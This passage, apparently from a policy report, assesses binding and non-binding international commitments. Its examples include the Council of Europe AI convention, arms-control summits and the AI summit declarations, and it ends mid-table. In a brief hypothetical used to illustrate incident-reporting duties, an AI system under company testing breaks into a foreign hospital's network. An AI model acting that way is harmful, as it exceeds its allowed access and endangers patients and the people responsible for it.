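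Registration is a weaker clue. The UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN, so registration suggests that at least one party regards the text as a treaty. Qatar waited six months before it applied to register the Doha minutes, and Bahrain objected. The International Court of Justice held that late or missing registration does not make a treaty any less binding, although the parties can't rely on an unregistered treaty before UN bodies. Non-binding memoranda can be hard to find. The Inner Temple Library's *FAQs Researching Treaties* notes that Britain neither registers nor publishes its own.

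American non-binding texts have become easier to find. A 2022 law requires the secretary of state to send Congress a monthly batch of the non-binding texts that could significantly affect foreign policy, and to publish them within 120 days after they take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that senators wanted this because such texts had multiplied while Congress saw less of them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, most G20 texts and general records of meetings don't have to go to Congress if they are public within 30 days.

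The law also exempts any non-binding text that the armed forces, the Defense Department or an intelligence agency concludes under its own authority. That could matter for the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi announced. A non-binding memorandum on how the channel works should probably go to Congress and then to the public if the Treasury or the State Department signs it, but neither step is required if the Pentagon does. The leaders of the two foreign affairs committees can normally demand a text, but not one that falls under the defence exemption. The senior opposition member of the Senate committee used this power in April 2025 to demand the arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and Congress received the text the next month.

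### Obligation, precision and delegation

A reader wants to know more than whether a promise is legally binding. Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Duncan Snidal proposed three scales in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000).

Obligation is how legally binding a promise is. It ranges from a text that denies any legal effect to an unconditional legal duty. Precision is how clearly the promise sets out what a government is to do. A promise is precise if two honest readers would agree on whether the government had done what it promised. Delegation is how much power the parties give to an outside body, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret the rules, check what governments do or settle disputes.

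A promise can be high on one scale and low on another. Abbott and colleagues rated US-Soviet arms-control treaties high on obligation and precision but low on delegation, and the G7 low on all three.

The invented sentences below all deal with reporting AI incidents. The first five belong in a non-binding text and the last three in a treaty.

| Sentence | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
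| We recognise the risk that an AI incident in one country may harm others. | None | Low | None |
| We encourage the sharing of information about AI incidents. | None | Low | None |
| We intend to share information about serious AI incidents. | Political | Low | None |
| We will each name an office by 30 June to report serious AI incidents to the others. | Political | Medium | None |
| Participants will notify one another within 24 hours of any incident listed in the annex. | Political | High | None |
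| Each party shall take appropriate measures to share information about serious AI incidents. | Legal | Low | None |
| Each party shall notify the others within 24 hours of any incident listed in the annex. | Legal | High | None |
| Each party shall notify the others within 24 hours of any incident listed in the annex, subject to inspection by an agency whose findings are final. | Legal | High | High |

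Suppose an AI system that a company is testing breaks into a foreign hospital's network. A government that has only recognised the risk can say nothing without breaking its word. A government that has said it intends to share information can send a short summary months later. A government with a treaty duty to take "appropriate measures" is legally bound, but it can argue that an annual meeting of experts is an appropriate measure.

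A government that has made the non-binding 24-hour promise has less leeway. If the annex lists attacks on hospitals, the government must report by Saturday night or clearly break its word. This political promise is more useful to the hospital than the vague treaty duty, as long as the government cares about its reputation.

However, the other governments have to know that there was an incident, and a government that hides the break-in also hides the fact that it owed anyone a warning. Making the duty legal doesn't help, but an inspector who can read the company's records might. Delegation matters most when only the government that made a promise knows whether it has kept it.

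A precise commitment can also miss problems its drafters didn't foresee. A list of incidents agreed in 2026 may leave out whatever goes wrong in 2028, and a government could truthfully reply that the annex didn't include it. A vaguer duty to report anything "serious" would cover the new case but make it easier for governments to excuse not reporting. Careful drafters often use both, listing definite cases and then adding a general phrase for the rest.

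Leaders' statements on AI, like the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, mostly fall in the first few rows of the table. A statement that names an office or sets a date belongs further down, even if it has no legal force.

### A binding AI treaty that asks for little

The first international treaty on AI illustrates how a commitment can be binding without being demanding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a legally binding text that covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and is open to countries outside Europe.

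Its main requirement is that each party "adopt or maintain" measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The parties must also provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, set up or name an oversight body, and report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining.

All of this is law, but each government has wide choice in how to carry it out. The convention's word "maintain" allows a government that already has suitable rules to comply by keeping them. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, but it doesn't have to impose either. Parties that disagree about what the convention means must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means, and no court has automatic power to decide.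 On the three scales, the convention is high on obligation and low on precision and delegation.

The convention's coverage of private companies also varies by party. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must deal with the risks, either by applying the convention's main duties or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the choices so far. Norway will apply the main duties to private companies, the European Union will do so through its AI Act and related laws, and Ukraine chose other measures. Since private companies build the most powerful AI systems, this choice largely determines how much the convention can do about those systems.

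The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. It also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. It therefore does little to address military AI or dangerous systems still in the laboratory.

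As of 23 October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification. A government that signs a treaty shows that it supports the treaty and may join it, and must not undermine its purpose in the meantime. It accepts the treaty's duties only when it ratifies. The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Britain, Canada and Japan have also signed, as did the United States under Biden in September 2024. China, India and Russia have not signed.

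According to a Council of Europe announcement, the convention enters into force three months or slightly more after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The European Union is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 5 December, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 April 2027.

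The European Union, the first government to accept the convention, also had the least to change. It had already passed its AI Act when it signed, so it could comply mostly by applying its own law. For the EU, the convention therefore has little of what Downs and his colleagues called depth.

Defenders of such treaties reply that a framework is meant to be filled in later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer set no binding limits on any chemical, but governments added them two years later in the Montreal Protocol. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* gives another example, a protocol against illicit trade that members of the tobacco convention adopted in 2012 and that has been in force since 2018. The Council of Europe's convention could develop in the same way, since its parties will meet regularly once it is in force. But new evidence of a hole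 over Antarctica and a growing supply of substitute chemicals helped the ozone negotiators. A forecaster should look for similar conditions before expecting a vague AI treaty to become a strict one.

### The case for non-binding promises

Many people call non-binding texts soft law. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Abbott and Snidal used the term more broadly, for any arrangement that is weak on at least one of the three scales. By their definition, the AI convention is partly soft too. The debate below is only about whether a promise should be legally binding.

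Charles Lipson argued in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that governments often choose informal agreements over binding ones because they are quicker to make, easier to change, need no ratification, and attract less attention. One of his examples is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which John Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev settled with an exchange of messages and a secret assurance about American missiles in Turkey. A treaty would have taken months, and a Senate debate would have exposed the assurance.

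The argument about speed has some force for AI. The committee that drafted the Council of Europe's convention first met in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and more than four and a half years later the convention is still not in force.

But governments can agree on a treaty quickly when they are frightened enough. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told the public nothing for two days. The G7 leaders, meeting in Tokyo in early May, called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. Governments adopted one on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion. It helped that an international agency already existed to host the talks, and that the convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect. The governments also made it voluntary to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

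Avoiding ratification is a smaller advantage in the United States than it looks. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, but presidents can also make binding agreements under existing laws, earlier treaties or their own constitutional powers, according to the Congressional Research Service. Going through parliament is also useful because it shows other governments that support for the promise extends beyond the current leader. They have good reason to want that assurance, since American compliance with the Rio promises fell under a new president.

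Abbott and Snidal put more weight on learning. When governments don't know how a rule will work out, they may refuse to be bound by it but agree to try it. For example, they could agree to report any training run above a certain threshold of computing power. If they found after a year that the threshold covered harmless systems and missed dangerous ones, they could change it at the next meeting. If the threshold were in the main text of a treaty, every party might have to ratify the change.

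Good drafting can give a treaty some of the same flexibility. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without a new round of ratification. So the need to learn is a strong argument against fixing technical details in a treaty's main text, but a weaker one against having a treaty. That argument also assumes that governments will return to the subject and review what they tried, because otherwise they will learn very little.

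### The case against them

People most often object to non-binding promises because a government can drop them overnight. A treaty usually requires notice, which gives the other parties time to respond, but the notice can be short. A party can leave the Council of Europe's AI convention about three months after giving notice. That might be enough time to prepare for the loss of a reporting system, but not for a rival's return to a dangerous project. An AI treaty's withdrawal clause is therefore worth checking before assuming that the treaty will last.

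Critics also point out that nobody has a legal remedy when a government breaks a political promise. If a state breaks a treaty, the injured state can demand compensation and may, within limits, suspend some of its own legal duties in response. If a state breaks a summit promise, other states can respond only in ways that were already legal, such as cancelling a visit or ending technical cooperation.

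Legal remedies do little for a promise that must be kept within hours. A hospital under attack from a runaway AI system needs a telephone call that night, whereas Qatar began its case in 1991 and received the final judgment in 2001. The Court also needs both governments' consent to hear a case, and most treaties don't give that consent in advance. Legal remedies matter more for slow disputes, such as whether a country's testing rules meet an agreed standard.

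A more serious worry is that a declaration may take the place of action. If leaders get the headline and voters think somebody is dealing with the problem, the pressure for real rules may fade. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what the leaders would have done without the declaration. But there is evidence that non-binding texts can achieve very little. In 2010 the World Health Organization's members adopted a voluntary code on recruiting doctors and nurses from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews in four rich countries eleven months and four years after the code's adoption. Both times, most of the people interviewed reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code.

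Defenders of soft law could reply that a treaty can also be a substitute for action, and may be a more convincing one. To judge between the two, it helps to know how often treaties achieve their aims.

### How well treaties have worked

Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to answer that question in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They looked for every study that had measured the effect of a treaty among more than two countries. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that they searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 such studies. They then pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

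The studies measured very different things, from child labour to trade flows. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (how much the estimate would typically vary by chance). A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, which is not quite the same as its size.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security), the team found no measurable benefit overall. Some treaties appeared to do harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties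 for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them. Critics of soft law make the same complaint about declarations.

The team also compared four kinds of treaty mechanisms for getting governments to comply: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. By enforcement, they mean penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing body.

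That is discouraging for proposals to control AI mainly through reports and reviews. Such proposals may still do better than the average suggests, because some are meant only to provide information. A treaty on incident warnings succeeds if the warnings arrive, even if the number of incidents stays the same.

These findings support only limited conclusions, for several reasons. Hoffman's team asked whether treaties changed final outcomes, much as von Furstenberg and Daniels asked whether inflation fell. That is a harder test than Toronto's. Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers have not studied some treaties rigorously enough to show a benefit. Governments also choose which treaties to join. A country may join a human rights treaty because conditions there are getting worse and it is under pressure. The treaty will then look harmful even if it helped a little. Simmons, who disagreed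 with von Stein over this problem, warns that the statistical corrections for it are highly imperfect.

The same caution applies to enforcement, because governments that accept penalties in advance may be those that already planned to comply. The penalties might therefore explain only part of their compliance. Still, the finding fits the argument of Downs and his colleagues that demanding agreements won't hold without punishment for violations.

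Perhaps the most surprising result is that studies found the largest changes when they measured a treaty's effect from signing, much smaller ones when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from entry into force, when the legal duty begins. Hoffman's team thinks that the influence governments have on one another while they negotiate and sign matters more than the law that follows. Von Stein's work on Article VIII suggests another explanation, that governments prepare to comply before they sign.

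On either explanation, most of the change comes before the duty is legally binding. That doesn't show that a non-binding declaration would work as well, since the governments in these studies were signing treaties and may have acted early because they expected a legal duty to follow. A summit declaration creates no such expectation unless it also starts treaty negotiations, as the G7's call after Chernobyl helped to do.

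Hoffman's team also found signs that treaties had less effect when more countries negotiated them, possibly because each additional government wanted to weaken something in the text. An AI statement that every G20 member must accept faces the same risk. The study excluded treaties between two countries, so it offers no direct evidence on what a binding agreement between the United States and China would achieve.

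## What became of summit statements on nuclear weapons and cyber theft

Toronto's scores cover only the G7 and G20, and Hoffman's team left out treaties between two countries, so readers have to judge promises between rival powers case by case. For each case, they can ask what the text contained, what existed two years later, and what explains the difference.

### Geneva, 1985

Ronald Reagan first met Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. Their joint statement (Reagan Library, 1985) covers 13 subjects, from nuclear weapons to fusion research. People remember one sentence, in which the two sides agreed "that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders also promised that neither country would seek military superiority. Neither promise required a specific action or set a deadline.

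Another clause, which few people noticed, called for experts from both countries to study the idea of centres for reducing nuclear risk. A promise to study something normally has little value.

This time the study led to an agreement. According to the history in the State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), the idea for the centres grew out of talks between the White House and Congress, particularly Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. Experts met twice in 1986. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to start formal negotiations when they met again that October, and these took two short rounds in 1987. The foreign ministers signed the agreement on 15 September, less than two years after Geneva, and the centres opened the following April. According to the Reagan Library (1988), Reagan put the American centre in the State Department under an assistant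 secretary.

Under the agreement, a satellite link connected the two centres, and each had to notify the other of missile launches that two agreements from the 1970s already covered. Their staff had to meet at least once a year. Either government could leave with 12 months' notice. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord* accurately described the agreement as modest, since neither side gave up any weapons. But the two governments could add to the list of notifications, and they did. The centres also carried inspection notices and data for later arms treaties.

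The clause probably succeeded because it cost little, had support in Congress and assigned a task to particular people. The leaders also returned to it eleven months later, which helped.

The preparations for the Geneva summit would have misled anyone trying to forecast its outcome. According to Hunt and Reynolds in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, the Americans failed to produce a draft statement beforehand because Reagan's advisers were fighting over missile defence. Moscow suspected that Washington wasn't serious about the meeting.

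The promise not to seek superiority had much less effect. Within a year Gorbachev was telling his aides that the United States had not given up that goal. *Reykjavik*, by Blanton and Savranskaya, also reports that some Pentagon officials spoke openly of "space dominance" as the purpose of Reagan's missile defence programme, while Reagan said it was meant to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Nobody had defined superiority, so neither government could show that the other had broken the promise.

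The famous sentence has lasted longest. The two governments put it in the preamble to the 1987 agreement on the centres. The five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, about seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. According to an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed it in Shenzhen in November 2026 (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

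Meanwhile, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) noted that this left no legally binding limits and no active negotiations on new ones. Governments can evidently repeat the sentence while the limits disappear, though it may still do some good, for instance by giving officials who oppose a risky plan something to quote to their colleagues.

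### Reykjavik and the missile treaty

The Geneva statement also called for early progress towards an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a new mobile missile that could hit targets across Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to offer talks and, if they failed, to station 572 American missiles in Europe. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel those missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The Soviets refused, and walked out of the talks in 1983.

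Gorbachev proposed a quick working meeting in the autumn of 1986, and he and Reagan met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. They agreed to limit each side to 100 intermediate-range warheads worldwide, with none in Europe, and the Soviet side accepted, in principle, inspections on its territory. Blanton and Savranskaya write that the two leaders then agreed to eliminate all nuclear explosive devices by 1996. Hunt and Reynolds find the minutes unclear on whether the leaders meant all nuclear weapons, long-range ones or only ballistic missiles.

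The talks failed over the word "laboratories". Gorbachev would accept the cuts only if the United States confined its tests of space-based missile defence to laboratories, and Reagan refused. The meeting ended without an agreement, so anyone who judged it by its text would have concluded that it achieved nothing.

Fourteen months later, on 8 December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington. The treaty's central bargain was essentially the one Moscow had rejected in 1981.

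Both leaders now needed a deal. Hunt and Reynolds put the Soviet military's share of the economy at 20 to 30 per cent, which left little for Gorbachev's reforms at home. Reagan was in trouble over secret arms sales to Iran, and his party had lost control of the Senate. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that tying a deal on the missiles to limits on space defence only gave the Americans an excuse for doing nothing. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, agreed the next day to separate the two issues. The Americans put forward a draft treaty within a week.

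Reykjavik still mattered, because that draft reflected what the leaders had agreed there. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev believed the meeting also convinced Gorbachev that he and Reagan could work together. Even if Chernyaev was right, a treaty became possible only after Gorbachev dropped the condition over which the meeting had failed.

The treaty had depth. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years. They destroyed 2,692, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American, according to the US government's International Information Programs office.

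Inspectors first checked each side's declared missiles 30 to 90 days after the INF Treaty took effect. They could then make up to 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019). They also watched the other side cut up or blow up its missiles. Up to 30 inspectors could stay permanently outside one factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Both governments had to update their figures on missiles and sites every six months, according to the history in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). By one Federation of American Scientists count, 129 American inspection teams took part in the destruction over three years.

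The right to inspect ended in May 2001, although the ban had no end date. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the ban with a new cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own.

The American account of how Russia did it shows how a precise rule can fail. The treaty allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to be tested from a fixed launcher at ranges beyond 500 kilometres. It also allowed tests from a mobile launcher at shorter ranges. In 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Daniel Coats, said Russia had run both kinds of test on the same missile and so developed the weapon the treaty prohibited. Inspectors who could visit only declared sites might have missed this too. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019.

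### The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016

Barack Obama brought 47 countries together in Washington in April 2010 to keep terrorists from getting material for a nuclear bomb. The leaders endorsed his goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. They didn't define "vulnerable", and the plan that went with their communiqué was voluntary.

The more useful promises were in separate national statements, which diplomats nicknamed house gifts. About 30 governments brought one, and each chose what to promise. Ukraine promised to get rid of all its highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, by the next summit, in Seoul in March 2012. The last shipment left that month, bringing the total removed to more than 230 kilograms.

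By the 2012 Seoul summit, governments had carried out about 80% of the national pledges made in 2010, according to *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012). That figure is close to a typical Toronto score and calls for the same caution, because some governments had been planning the work for years. An American programme to collect highly enriched uranium from research reactors, for example, had begun in 2004.

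Still, at the fourth and last summit, in Washington in 2016, Obama said that countries had removed or secured more than 3.8 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, enough for over 150 weapons. Fourteen countries and Taiwan had none left. These were the host's own figures, but a uranium shipment is much harder to fake than a promise in a speech, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors civilian material in most of those places.

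From 2012 on, groups of willing governments also made joint pledges, known as gift baskets. At the third summit, in The Hague in 2014, 35 countries promised to build the IAEA's security guidelines into their national rules and to invite outside experts to review their arrangements. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join at the time. The pledge was stronger because it didn't need the consent of all 53 participants, but it didn't cover several of the countries that mattered most.

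The format seems to explain much of what the summits achieved. Leaders met every two years and expected to report on what they had done, so a president who had promised to ship out uranium had reason to do it before the next summit. The United States and Russia also helped with the removals. The summits did far less about military stocks, which make up more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable material, because the countries that own them preferred not to discuss them.

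Progress slowed after the meetings stopped. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research group in Washington, counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in 2012, 24 in 2016, and 22 in both 2018 and 2023. Officials from many of the participating countries still meet in a contact group, but it can't give their leaders a public occasion to announce commitments or a deadline for acting.

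The end of the summits may not be the main reason removals of nuclear material slowed. The easiest removals came first, and relations between the United States and Russia had collapsed. Russia ended most of its nuclear security work with the United States in late 2014 and stayed away from the 2016 summit.

The summits did help one treaty, the convention on protecting nuclear material. Governments had agreed in 2005 to strengthen it, but too few had ratified the amendment for it to take effect. At all four summits, leaders pressed one another to ratify, and the amendment entered into force in May 2016, five weeks after the last summit.

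### Obama and Xi on commercial hacking, 2015

American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, the White House announced that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise covered theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage. The Chinese government published matching language in its own list of results from the visit.

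The wording left large loopholes. Chinese intelligence officers could steal the plans of a fighter jet to learn how to shoot it down without breaking the promise, though they probably would break it if they passed the plans to a state-owned aircraft maker that sells abroad. The word "knowingly" also let a government say it had not known what its hackers were doing.

But the promise came with procedures for following up. The two governments agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year, and set up a hotline for cases where the answers were unsatisfactory. The first talks took place that December.

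The best public evidence on what happened next is *Redline Drawn* (2016), in which the security company FireEye examined 72 groups it believed to be based in China or working in China's interest. FireEye found 262 intrusions into company and government networks between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly number fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

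FireEye dated the start of that drop to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the summit, which suggests that the deal did not start it. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them, which gave officers less freedom to steal secrets on the side.

The fall in intrusions may be smaller than it looks, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, and hackers who become more careful leave fewer traces. FireEye thought that the remaining operations were more focused.

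The case for the deal is that it may have kept the number of intrusions down. Shortly before Xi's visit, American officials told newspapers they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to settle the matter before the leaders met. If the threat of sanctions changed Chinese behaviour, the promise was how Beijing gave way, and the date of the agreement matters less than the pressure that preceded it.

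In October 2017, two years after making the promise, the two governments said they would continue to keep it. But the next month American prosecutors charged three people at a Chinese security firm with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble, in a campaign that had continued until May 2017. The prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government.

In November 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that China had not stopped its commercial hacking. In December, prosecutors charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from dozens of companies. The deputy attorney general said this broke China's 2015 promise, but China denied the accusation.

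By then the two governments were in a trade war, and Washington had already imposed tariffs, partly over technology theft, so Beijing had less to lose by ignoring the promise. The hacking also seems to have moved from the army to the security ministry, whose hackers were harder to catch. The promise would have looked like a success after one year, but probably like a failure after three.

### Trump and Kim, 2018

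Donald Trump and North Korean leader Kim Jong Un signed a joint statement of little more than a page when they met in Singapore on 12 June 2018. In it, North Korea "commits to work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", and Trump promised security guarantees in return. The statement did not define denuclearisation, set a timetable, list sites or provide for inspectors.

Both leaders could sign because each could interpret the phrase differently. Washington took it to mean that North Korea would give up its nuclear weapons. North Korea's state news agency said in December 2018 that it also meant removing the American nuclear threat from the region, and that this had to come first. On that reading, the United States might have to give up its promise to defend South Korea with nuclear weapons before Kim gave up anything.

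Trump and Kim learned how far apart their positions were when they met in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex in return for relief from sanctions, but the Americans wanted other nuclear sites included. Trump said that Kim had wanted all the sanctions lifted, while North Korea's foreign minister said that Kim had asked to lift only the parts of five UN resolutions that hurt ordinary people. The leaders cancelled lunch and left without a joint statement.

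By June 2020 North Korea had not given up any weapons under the Singapore statement. It had resumed short-range missile tests, and that month it blew up the office where it had held talks with South Korea. It paused long-range missile tests until 2022, but Kim had announced the pause in April 2018, before meeting Trump.

The statement also had a clause on returning the remains of Americans who had died in the Korean War. Six weeks after the summit, North Korea handed over 55 boxes. Both governments knew what the clause meant, and Kim gave up almost nothing by keeping it.

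The Hanoi and Reykjavik summits both ended without an agreed text, but only Reykjavik led to a treaty. Within five months of Reykjavik, the Soviet Union had dropped its main condition and American negotiators had presented a complete draft. After Hanoi, the United States and North Korea held one round of working talks, in Stockholm in October 2019, which broke down within a day. A failed summit is easier to judge after a few months, when it is clearer whether negotiators have started exchanging drafts.

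### What a good warning line specifies

Two American-Soviet agreements provide a standard for judging any promise to warn a rival, including the AI incident channel. Diplomats at a disarmament conference in Geneva negotiated the first, and working groups attached to the arms-control talks prepared the second, so neither came from a summit.

The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) set up what became known as the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments signed it on 20 June, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their leaders' messages travelled. The main text is only a few sentences long. Each government had to keep the link working on its own territory at all times and promptly deliver any message from the other leader to its own.

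An annex set out the practical details. A telegraph cable was to run from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier would take over if the cable failed. Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English, so each government had to supply the other with four sets of teleprinters for its own alphabet, with a year's spare parts. Their embassies would deliver the tapes for the coding machines. The Soviet Union would pay the rent on the cable from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States would pay it from Washington to London, and they would split the rest.

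The memorandum had nothing comparable on when to use the hotline. American negotiators had argued in December 1962 that listing every situation in advance was neither necessary nor desirable. They wanted to keep the hotline for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. Leaders could therefore use it for a danger nobody had foreseen, but they had no duty to use it at all.

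The United States used the hotline during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, so that Moscow would not misread them. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* also records the hotline's use in the 1973 war and later work to add satellite circuits and fax machines.

The duty to warn dates from the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (State Department, 1971), which sets out four kinds of event and what a government must do about each.

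| What happens | What the government must do |
|---|---|
| An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war | Tell the other side immediately; the weapon's owner must try to make it harmless or destroy it |
| Warning systems detect unidentified objects, or there are signs of interference with those systems, and this could lead to nuclear war | Tell the other side immediately |
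| A government plans to launch a missile beyond its own territory towards the other country | Tell the other side in advance |
| Any other unexplained nuclear incident occurs | Act so that the other side is less likely to misread it; each side may also send or ask for information |

The 1971 agreement called for urgent messages to go over the hotline, and so supplied the duties that the 1963 memorandum lacked. It was also legally binding, and the United States registered it with the UN in January 1972 (United Nations, *Agreement on measures to reduce the risk of outbreak of nuclear war*, 1971).

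The first two duties apply only if the event could lead to nuclear war, and the government that has had the accident decides whether it could. Officials who are embarrassed by an accident can therefore avoid reporting it by arguing that there was never any real danger. The duty to announce a missile launch has no such condition, and it's the easiest of the four to check because the other side's radar or satellites can usually detect an unannounced launch.

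It is also the one that the two governments later extended. The 1971 rule left out many launches, such as those that stayed within a country's own territory. At the Moscow summit in May 1988, Reagan's and Gorbachev's governments signed an agreement to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range or submarine-based ballistic missile. The State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) presents the 1988 agreement as filling gaps in the earlier ones. The notices went through the risk reduction centres that had begun as a clause in the Geneva statement. When Russia suspended its part in the last arms-control treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending the notices.

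Even a well-designed warning line has limits, because it works best when at least one side knows that something has gone wrong and wants the other to know it too. In November 1983 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, warned that a NATO exercise called Able Archer might be cover for a surprise attack. The hotline and the 1971 agreement were both in place, but Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, later admitted that Washington had not realised how frightened Moscow was. Washington therefore did not know that it had anything to explain.

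### Which features went with results

The promises that led to results usually included a specific next step. Experts had a subject to study, Ukraine had a deadline to meet, and North Korea had boxes of remains to hand over. Appointing a negotiator was not enough. The Singapore statement named the US secretary of state to lead further talks, but it did not establish a shared understanding of what the talks were for.

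Outsiders could also see whether most of these promises had been kept. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, and aircraft and ships carried the uranium away. The hacking promise was the hardest to check, and people still disagree about how much it achieved.

Having another leaders' meeting to prepare for also seems to have helped. Officials worked towards the Washington summit of 1987 and each Nuclear Security Summit. But the follow-up meeting in Hanoi only exposed a disagreement that the first summit's statement had hidden.

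Self-interest probably mattered more than any of these. Gorbachev needed to spend less on weapons, Reagan needed a success, and Xi wanted to avoid sanctions. Readers can't directly observe what leaders want, but they can look at what each leader stands to lose if the promise fails, and whether that is likely to last. Xi's reason for restraint, for example, weakened once the United States imposed tariffs anyway.

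These four sets of promises are famous because something dramatic came of them, good or bad, and few people write about the statements that were forgotten. Four features that may each be present or absent make 16 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The cases can suggest what to look for, but they can't show which feature made a promise succeed. Nor can they show how often to expect success, for which average compliance is still a better starting point, despite its faults.

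Less famous summits also don't fit the pattern. In Vienna in June 1979, Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty that set exact limits on long-range missiles and bombers, defined its terms carefully, and relied on satellites to check compliance. Six months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Senate never voted on the treaty, though both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986, when Reagan abandoned them.

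## What the international AI summits promised and what followed

The Nuclear Security Summits achieved the most while governments had another meeting to prepare for. The AI summits have had the same advantage, since each has ended with the next one already planned. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027.

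Governments agreed a text at each summit, and in Seoul they agreed two.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Strongest words on risk | Date or named body | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, through a mix of leaders, ministers and officials | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Another meeting in 2024 | No country that attended |
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | A "broad range of risks" | A network of safety institutes, with no date | Most Bletchley countries, which were not in the session |
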